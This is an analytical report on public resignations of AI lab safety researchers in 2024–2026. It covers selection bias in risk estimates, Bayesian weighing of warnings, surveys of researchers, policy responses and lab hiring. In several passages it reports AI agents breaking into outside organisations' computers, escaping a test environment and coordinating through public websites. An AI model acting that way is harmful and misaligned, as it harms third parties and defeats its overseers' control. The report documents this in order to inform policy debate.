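The people who issue warnings are not a random sample of the people who know about AI. Someone who fears AI has more reason than most to join a lab known for safety, and the staff who fear it most have the strongest reason to leave. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 900 put the chance of extinction at 1%, 80 put it at 25% and 20 put it at 70%. The average estimate is 4.3%. Then ten of the most worried and four of the moderately worried resign and speak publicly, while the 900 see no reason to. The public would hear an average estimate of 57%, about 13 times the field's average, even though nobody in this invented example lied.

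A survey at a Harvard University event on AI risk shows how much answers can depend on who is asked. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers who answered an almost identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The paper attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend, but also to differences in wording and two years of AI progress.

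Coxon seems to fit this pattern. He moved to Anthropic because he thought it was more open about safety, and Goertzel found that Coxon was worried about AI before any lab hired him. Marks remarked that more senior employees are more concerned. They may have become more worried as they learned more, but selection may also explain the difference. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that put more weight on safety, so its most senior people might well have been the most worried whatever they later learned.

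Selection can also work in the other direction. Someone who thinks AI is hopelessly dangerous may refuse to work at a lab, and employees who own shares have a reason to believe things will turn out well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these effects is stronger inside the labs.

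Outsiders can look for people whose minds have changed. They learn little about what happened between 2021 and 2026 from a researcher who was frightened in both years. Dario Amodei wrote that he saw little sense in slowing AI down in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently by themselves or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He now calls the situation "totally different", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Shaya Zarkesh, who once believed the world was better off with Anthropic in it, also changed his mind while working there. Their reasons could still be wrong, but their views are less likely to come from a fixed temperament.

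### How much one warning should change a listener's mind

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, helps compare a vague warning with a specific one as evidence. The numbers in this example are invented and do not estimate the actual risk.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is high. She then hears a sincere but vague warning from a departing researcher. If the danger is high, there is a 90% chance that somebody will issue such a warning. If it isn't, the chance is still 60%, because labs employ many people who were already worried.

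She can work out the answer by imagining 1,000 worlds like hers. The danger is high in 200 of them, and a vague warning appears in 180 of those. It also appears in 480 of the other 800. The danger is therefore high in 180 of the 660 worlds with a warning, so the warning raises her estimate from 20% to about 27%.

Suppose instead that she hears a specific disclosure, such as test results showing that a lab released a model it knew it could not control. If the danger is high, the chance that somebody publishes this is 0.5, because evidence is harder to obtain and riskier to share. If the danger is low, the chance is 0.05, because such results would rarely exist. The disclosure appears in 100 of the 200 dangerous worlds and in 40 of the 800 others, so her estimate rises to 100 out of 140, or about 71%.

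The specific disclosure is less likely than the vague warning whether or not the danger is high, but it changes her estimate of the danger much more. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence is when the danger is high than when it isn't. The vague warning is one and a half times as likely, and the disclosure is ten times as likely.

Readers who disagree about Coxon may disagree about the 0.6, the chance of a resignation like his if the danger isn't real. Someone who thinks the labs are so full of worried people that such a resignation was bound to happen might put it at 0.85, which would leave the listener with a 21% chance that the danger is real. Someone who thinks well-paid researchers almost never quit over a danger that isn't there might put it at 0.3, which would leave her at 43%. If she suspected a stunt, she would have to raise the 0.6, since people can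 stage a warning whether or not the danger is real, but ruling out a stunt does not bring the figure down to zero.

Counting resignations can mislead her badly. If she treated ten vague warnings as ten independent pieces of evidence, she would reach about 94%. But the people who issue them have often read the same books, worked in the same buildings and talked to one another before leaving. If all ten warnings have the same cause, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

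The lack of documents that Forlini complains about should also affect the listener's estimate. If the listener expects a specific disclosure half the time when the danger is high and rarely when it is low, and none appears, her estimate that the danger is high should fall from 20% to about 12%. But silence is weaker evidence when contracts make disclosure risky. If contracts reduce the two chances of disclosure to 10% and 1%, her estimate should fall only to about 19%.

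Listeners in September 2026 had specific evidence to consider as well as a vague warning, because OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. But lapses in controlling today's models are a poor guide to the chance of extinction.

### What other researchers think

Several people who have worked at the labs have made their estimates public. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two others from the same period. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These figures don't measure the same thing, and they come from people who chose to give an estimate. Lambert thinks a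 substantial group of lab employees hold views like Coxon's, but isn't sure they are a majority.

For years, people who wanted a wider view relied on AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers' forecasts. In 2022 the group surveyed 738 people who had attended leading AI conferences, and 48% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

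Campaigners still cite these results. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW in November 2026 that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The 2023 survey partly supports him. On one wording, just over half the respondents chose 10% or more, but on another the median was 5%. Respondents were also judging the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and people could survive the latter.

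Critics objected to the surveys themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the criticism that speculation about the future distracts society from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argued that asking researchers to put a probability on extinction treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

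O'Donovan's team at University College London used an open question instead, asking researchers which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with almost 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. On a separate question, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. But the survey ran in mid-2024, two years before the Hugging Face attack, and only about one in thirteen of the researchers invited started it. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction might still name misinformation because it is already happening.

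Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT asked 272 experts on AI risk about disaster more directly. The experts judged that there was at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years (University of Queensland, 2026). Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the same experts saw a 20% chance, over the same period, that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people. People who specialise in AI risk probably worry about it more than other researchers do, so the selection problem applies to them too.

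The news site Cybernews ran the most recent survey from 1 to 9 October, after Coxon's thread. More than four in ten of its 103 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the other results. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But 38% thought human misuse was the greatest danger of the next ten years, and 20% chose misalignment. About 39% wanted to slow the most advanced AI, and another 16% wanted a temporary pause. With so few respondents, sampling error alone is about ten points either way.

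| Survey | When | Who answered | What they judged | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 conference attendees | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | 48% gave at least 10% | If Anyone Builds It |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents | Chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
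| University College London | June to July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | The one thing that worries them most | 3% named existential risk | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Queensland and MIT | Published June 2026 | 272 AI risk experts | Chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years | At least 10% | University of Queensland |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Chance of an AI catastrophe this century | More than 40% gave at least 10% | Alliancy |

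Hubinger and Coxon said that AI *could* kill everyone, and plenty of researchers give that a chance of 10% or more. In the week of Coxon's resignation, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times described a stronger view, that AI *will* lead to human extinction, as "a fringe opinion among industry experts". Taken literally, that was right, because someone who holds the stronger view must put the chance well above half, while on one wording of the question at least half of the 2023 respondents put it at 5% or less.

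Hubinger's estimate is still more extreme in one respect, because he meant extinction within ten years, while the researchers in the table were judging a longer period or a wider range of disasters. The five surveys therefore can't show how unusual his estimate is.

Researchers' forecasts are also unstable. In 2022 the median researcher gave AI an even chance of matching humans at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI's model solved one in September 2026. That supports lab staff who expect fast progress, but it doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

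### What earlier leavers got right and wrong

The clearest failure is a prediction Newport remembers from 2023, when a former OpenAI engineer was certain that the company was months away from runaway recursive self-improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic still wrote "we are not there yet." Anyone who believed the engineer would have been badly wrong about the date, and Coxon's warning also depends on a date.

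Warnings about competition have proved more accurate. Hinton said in 2023 that the rivalry between Google and Microsoft could grow into a global race, and the American president now describes AI as a contest with China. Steven Adler wrote in January 2025 that labs cutting corners would push all the others to speed up. Anthropic has since loosened its safety policy, citing competitors as one reason, and executives at several labs now say that they can't safely slow down alone. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026 is a small counterexample. Miles Brundage's claim that no lab was ready for AGI has also gained support, since Hubinger and Pachocki have said much the same about their own companies.

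OpenAI's conduct is harder to judge. Jan Leike wrote in 2024 that safety had taken second place to products, and Daniel Kokotajlo had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI took weeks to notice some of its models' break-ins, which fits both descriptions. However, nobody has shown that the computing power Leike's team lacked would have prevented the hacking. Anthropic, where Leike went next, also discovered only in a later review that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January, so the incidents don't show that OpenAI was unusually careless.

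Joe Benton's worry about secrecy also has some support. The public learned in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems in May. That is much less serious than a company losing control of a dangerous system without telling anyone, but it shows that months can pass before an incident becomes public.

Most of these successes concern how companies behave under pressure, which employees are well placed to observe. They give outsiders a reason to listen when someone leaves a lab and describes what is happening there, but they don't show that the same people can estimate the chance of extinction, an ability nobody has had an opportunity to test.

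Some of the newer warnings include dates. Williams's 70% applies to the next three years, so if AI development continues without regulation or a slowdown until late 2029 and no catastrophe follows, his estimate will look too high, though he left a 30% chance of that outcome. Amodei, who has not left his lab, warned in September 2026 that without sufficient safeguards, AI could within six to twelve months be capable of directing swarms of agents powerful enough to take over large parts of the internet. Outsiders will be able to assess that warning by September 2027, but if it hasn't happened, they will still have to work out whether he was wrong or the safeguards worked.

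## What have the resignations changed in law and policy?

Within three days of Jacob Coxon's thread, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action on AI. But he wasn't responsible for everything governments did next. Politicians had already written several of the bills, and they had another reason to act because the labs' own models had been breaking into other organisations' computers all summer.

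A policy counts as an effect of a resignation if an official acted after it, cited it, and would probably not have acted without it. Anyone can check the first two conditions. The third is needed because politicians cite whatever supports a bill they already have. Judging it takes some guesswork, but knowing when the official started work and what else was in the news helps. These conditions will miss an official who changed course because of a resignation and never mentioned it.

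The attack on Hugging Face is an example of an event with a fairly clear effect on policy. Two weeks before Coxon resigned, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, following the attack, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a pending House bill to cover model containment. It's hard to think of another reason to ask for containment rules that month.

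### 2024: letters, a hearing and a veto

Former OpenAI staff drew attention in Washington in 2024, but their departures did not lead to a law. That July, five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to Sam Altman to ask whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety, and whether it would stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements. Jan Leike had complained about computing power and Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign the agreement, so the senators were largely repeating what departing staff had said, and probably would not have written the letter otherwise. OpenAI replied that it stood by the 20%, but it now meant safety work across the whole company, whereas it had first promised the computing power for the problem Leike's team worked on.

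In September 2024 William Saunders told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AGI might be only three years away, and that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Senators could have followed up the second claim with the company. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, already agreed with Saunders, having proposed licensing advanced AI a year earlier. Congress passed no legislation in response to his testimony.

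Former staff tried to influence California's decision on SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that regulation was a job for Congress. In August, Kokotajlo and Saunders published a letter saying that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company, and that its opposition did not surprise them. The next month, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. He vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

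A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers but leaves out the requirement for a shutdown switch. The scandal over OpenAI's exit papers may help explain why whistleblower protection survived, although an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto also recommended it. The scandal probably also influenced Senator Chuck Grassley, who wrote to OpenAI about its agreements in August 2024 and introduced a federal whistleblower bill nine months later. If the 2024 resignations influenced any legislation, it was most likely these two bills, and in both cases the leaked contracts probably mattered more than the warnings about superintelligence.

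The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) therefore exaggerated in saying that Congress had ignored everyone before Coxon, but it was right that Congress rarely passes AI legislation. One recent Congress considered more than 150 AI bills, and none became law, so a resignation that doesn't lead to a federal law has done no worse than nearly every other attempt to get one.

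### Congress after Coxon's thread

The reaction in September 2026 was broader than the reaction to earlier warnings by lab staff and included lawmakers who don't often push hard on AI, according to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, a Reuters report in The Korea Times.

Several lawmakers cited Coxon. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing the Commerce Department, said on ABC's *The View* that he had read "that whole tweet thread" and found it "highly concerning", according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. His concern was notable because he had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, an effort the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The News International credited Coxon's resignation with getting Cruz to back a safety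 bill alongside John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

But Thune had already said in July that the bill was long in the making, The Korea Times reported. He and Klobuchar had introduced an earlier version in November 2023, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Cruz also said that Elon Musk had told him the year before that AI had a 10–20% chance of destroying humanity, an estimate at least as alarming as Evan Hubinger's. The thread may have made Cruz more willing to promote the bill on television, but work on the bill had begun before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI in December, and the Thune bill was not among them.

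Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called the thread "exhibit number 739" for passing his AI Kill Switch Act, implying that he already had plenty of reasons. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the bill on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that this was two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Lieu had probably started work even before that disclosure, since two days is very little time to draft a bill and recruit a sponsor from the other party.

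The bill might not even have applied to the attack. It covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. OpenAI's agent used an unreleased model and had escaped from a test.

The table gives the start date of each measure that was in the news that week. Coxon posted on the evening of 8 September.

| Measure | When it began | What its backers cited | Source |
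|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz's safety bill | First version November 2023 | Cruz cited the thread and Musk's estimate | WLRN; IBTimes Australia |
| FRONTIER Act, requiring independent audits | Draft 4 June 2026, bill 23 July | Lori Trahan cited resignations and escaped models | Saxena; IBTimes Australia |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill 23 July | Lieu cited the thread | Broadband Breakfast; IBTimes Australia |
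| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Announced 3 September | Bernie Sanders cited a poll | WLRN; IBTimes Australia |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, on tracking AI agents | Announced 9 September | The Hugging Face attack | WLRN |
| California's law on AI auditors | Signed 9 September | Not reported | The Korea Times |

Two of these measures came the day after Coxon's thread but were probably not responses to it. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act that morning, but they can hardly have agreed on a bill overnight. Newsom signed the California law, the first in any state on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, that same Wednesday. Lawmakers had passed it by the end of their session on 31 August, so Coxon could at most have affected the day on which Newsom signed it.

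Senators also sent letters that week, and theirs were about the hacking. Hawley asked OpenAI for details of the Hugging Face attack, and Blumenthal asked Altman about reports that the company's agents had used public websites to coordinate with one another. Both senators had heard Saunders testify in 2024, but their letters concerned incidents that OpenAI could not deny.

Some proposals do seem to have come after the thread. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wrote the next day that Congress needed a special session on AI. Nothing suggests she planned this before Coxon posted, so he may well have influenced her. But only the House leadership could have granted her request. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that the House had four working days left before the November elections and that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a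 narrow bill on data centres. Johnson said on *Meet the Press* that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance, though some members complained that it would take work away from existing committees. One supporter, a senior Democrat on another committee, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." This lawmaker thought people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility, but liked the idea of a panel that would spare other committees' staff from having to learn about AI. Support for the committee is therefore poor evidence that Coxon had persuaded anyone of the danger.

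The idea has since met the resistance that Solender described. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, still would not rule it out in October. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both houses. Schumer has not said whether he supports the idea.

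John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill in the Senate on 16 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). By then Lieu's version had been in the House for almost eight weeks, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace, so Coxon's thread was only one of several possible prompts. Senators in both parties expected nothing to pass. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" asked Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, after listing the work Congress had left unfinished. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment", which suggests that he didn't consider the thread one.

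The FRONTIER Act's timetable is better evidence than any of these remarks, because it shows what Congress did with an existing bill. In August Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to amend and vote on it in September. On 17 September, nine days after the thread, its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped only for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The widely discussed warning did not get the bill moving any sooner. Eleven related bills had left the House Science Committee in July, and none had reached the floor.

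### Resignations and hacking incidents compared

Politicians faced both a summer of hacking and a viral resignation in September, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, though earlier events help a little. In February 2026, before any lab had admitted that its models had broken into other companies' systems, two researchers resigned publicly, and Congress showed no comparable interest. In July and August, when the hacking was public but no researcher had resigned over the race with an audience close to Coxon's, lawmakers sent OpenAI requests for information and Subramanyam sought his containment language. A late-July L.A. Times column, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), already attributed the momentum behind regulation to blunders by the technology companies.

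This comparison suggests that the incidents could lead to legislative work without a resignation, and that resignations led to much less when there were no incidents. Coxon seems to have made more politicians willing to talk about AI, including Republicans such as Luna. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, cited both causes, saying that "safety researchers are resigning" and that powerful models "are breaking out of their labs".

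February's resignations were also vaguer than Coxon's and attracted far fewer readers, which weakens the comparison. Nobody knows how Congress would have responded to his thread without that summer's hacking.

### Coxon before New York City Council

The clearest official response to the resignations came from New York City, where Coxon testified to the City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Alex Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo testified remotely. Menin said in a statement, "Whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

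Coxon's testimony was gloomier than his television interviews in September. He told the council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI systems, which "could end in human extinction" (ABC News, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). He said the companies moved fast and fixed things later, as start-ups do, and argued that this suited a photo-sharing app but not the most powerful technology ever built. He thought kill switches might help in the short term but that the world needed "some kind of slowdown on the frontier model development" (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*).

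OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also answered questions in public at the hearing, but they agreed to appear only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI division stayed away despite a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it. When Menin asked the companies how likely the worst case was, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer had also said that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that humans can keep it under control. That is a demanding standard for OpenAI, whose chief scientist had written a month earlier that no lab had adequately solved alignment.

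Menin acted after the resignations and cited the people who had made them, so the hearing meets the first two conditions. She might well have held a hearing without the resignations. Chen reported that the hearing followed a string of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, including those of several federal agencies. Menin told CBS News (*New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*) that the city had to act because the federal government was letting companies regulate themselves. But without Coxon, she would have had a different witness list and much less press coverage.

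The council was considering ten bills when Coxon testified. Menin sponsored one that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations. She argued that whistleblowers deserve to be "protected, rewarded and heard", so this bill is the most likely of the ten to have been influenced by people like Coxon and Turner. Other bills would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances, and would require outside checks on some systems before anyone uses them in the city. A city can set conditions on the AI systems used there, but it has little power over how fast a company in San Francisco trains a new one, so passing all ten bills would not bring the slowdown Coxon asked for.

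### The White House accord

President Donald Trump rejected the warnings, and on 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. In late September he signed an accord with Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relied mainly on voluntary steps, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported that Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

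Coxon could have indirectly influenced the accord. His thread might have pushed the chief executives to ask for a slower pace four days later, and their request might have pushed Trump to offer something. If each step had an even chance, the chance that both happened would be about one in four, and Trump's public contempt for the fear of AI is a reason to go lower. Amodei had also signed the staff letter in July, so he was asking for ways to slow down before Coxon resigned.

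The result partly resembled Coxon's suggestion on *Meet the Press* that the labs regulate themselves for now, but he had also wanted Congress to insist on it and to prepare something more lasting. In October, Senator Schiff of California objected that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary rules to last, because a company that put safety first would fall behind. Steven Adler had made much the same argument when he announced his departure from OpenAI in January 2025, but it is a standard point in economics, so Schiff may not have got it from Adler.

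The administration has done more than Trump's "hoax" remark suggests. A White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. They also say that a Senate proposal to require approval before a company releases an advanced model would, in effect, formalize the administration's current approach.

### The midterms and the bills of December

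Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local measures restricting data centres.

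The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so it doesn't show whether voters were responding to warnings like Coxon's. A voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of extinction would have given the same answer. The ballot measures suggest that data centres accounted for much of the 56%. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A Democratic majority makes AI laws more likely, but there is no good evidence that the resignations helped elect it.

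By early December, members of Congress had put forward the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues took seriously. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The sponsors gave different reasons for their proposals.

The FRONTIER Act, a revision of the July bill, would set no binding federal safety standards. The July bill would have stopped states from adding new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". Trahan's November outline would let stricter state laws stand. This change came after Coxon's thread, but the election explains it better. Trahan now needs fewer Republican votes, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

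Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff explained his thinking in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), five days after Coxon's thread. He cited experts, industry executives and rogue AI agents, but named no one who had resigned, and said he had been hearing about the existential threat for years. He found it especially promising to put independent monitors inside the companies, an idea that Amodei, a serving chief executive, had proposed in an essay the day before. That essay's influence on Schiff's argument is clearer than the influence of any resignation.

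The **SAFE AI Act** is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline on 19 November. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models' capabilities grow. No other federal bill comes as close to the pacing Coxon wanted.

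The legislation's sponsors did not name Coxon. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, Jacobs pointed to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer mentioned recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". He may have had Coxon in mind, but warnings had also come from Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and more than a thousand signatories of the July letter, who had asked for help with pacing before Coxon left Anthropic.

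Most of the SAFE AI Act would also come too late by Coxon's reckoning. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If Congress passed the bill in its first week in January 2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, in July 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

Trump would have to sign the bill, and AP reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

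By December, politicians also had newer grievances to cite. AP reported that urgency in Congress grew that week because of hearings about an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, used the case to argue that technology companies can't police themselves. Coxon had made a similar claim three months earlier, but Warren's argument didn't depend on his.

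### Britain and the San Francisco lawsuit

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to get governments to agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes his warning that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction.

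Coxon had warned of the same thing, but so had Anthropic in June, so Burnham could have learned of it without a resignation. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact is so far only a plan for a negotiation. If it succeeds, it could address one of the reasons labs give for racing, that a country slowing down alone would fall behind.

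The lawsuit of 12 November relies on warnings from company leaders, not from people who resigned. Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the case rests on California's law against unfair business practices and cites the leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

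Lawyers have good reason to prefer those warnings, because courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, and a chief executive speaks for the company. Coxon was announcing his resignation when he posted, so Anthropic can say he was speaking only for himself. Hubinger's reply falls in between, because he still managed a team there but did not run the company. If the case goes to trial, the plaintiffs could call Coxon as a witness, and he would have to answer the companies' lawyers under oath.

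## What have they changed inside the labs and in hiring?

A lab can change its own conduct in a day, whereas a new law takes months. Labs also depend on a fairly small pool of researchers whom rivals want to hire. If warnings from former employees discouraged candidates or led more staff to leave, executives would have a strong reason to respond.

### Hiring and retention

There is little evidence that the resignations have changed the labs or their hiring. The best-known figures come from the 2025 talent report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. Among people who had joined at least two years earlier, Anthropic had kept 80% to the end of their second year, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI.

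Meta kept even fewer of its staff than OpenAI without any resignation like Jan Leike's, and pay or the prospect of valuable shares could explain much of the difference between labs. The report therefore doesn't establish that safety disputes cost OpenAI staff. It is a single snapshot, so it can't show whether OpenAI's losses grew after Leike left in May 2024, and it came out before any of the 2026 resignations. It also comes from an investor whose start-ups compete for the same engineers.

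Regular counts of departures and refused offers would be better evidence, but even they might miss an effect at a company growing as fast as Anthropic, which has been adding roughly six people a day. If Anthropic had lost one recruit in twenty because of Coxon's thread, it would have had about 26 fewer employees by early December, out of more than 5,000.

A change in applications would be hard to interpret, because a warning can attract people as well as deter them. A worried graduate who read the replies from Coxon's colleagues could reasonably decide, as Coxon once had, that Anthropic was the place to work.

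Amodei makes the strongest claim about recruits. He says rivals take more interest in a responsible practice once candidates have given it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it. Amodei's claim is also about people attracted by good conduct, so it is little evidence of whether a resignation puts anyone off.

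Josh Engels refused offers from Anthropic and OpenAI when he left Google DeepMind, but he is one person, and he had already left when Coxon posted.

### Where the leavers went

Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, a direct rival, so the industry had as many safety researchers as before. His move is good for safety if Anthropic is the more careful company, though it may also help Anthropic compete. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". He gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. The method was key to training the first AI assistants.

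Engels and Joe Benton went to METR to investigate incidents in which AI systems stray from human instructions or intentions, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Benton doubted that politicians would find the will to restrain AI "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which gives it the money to make some of the frontier visible.

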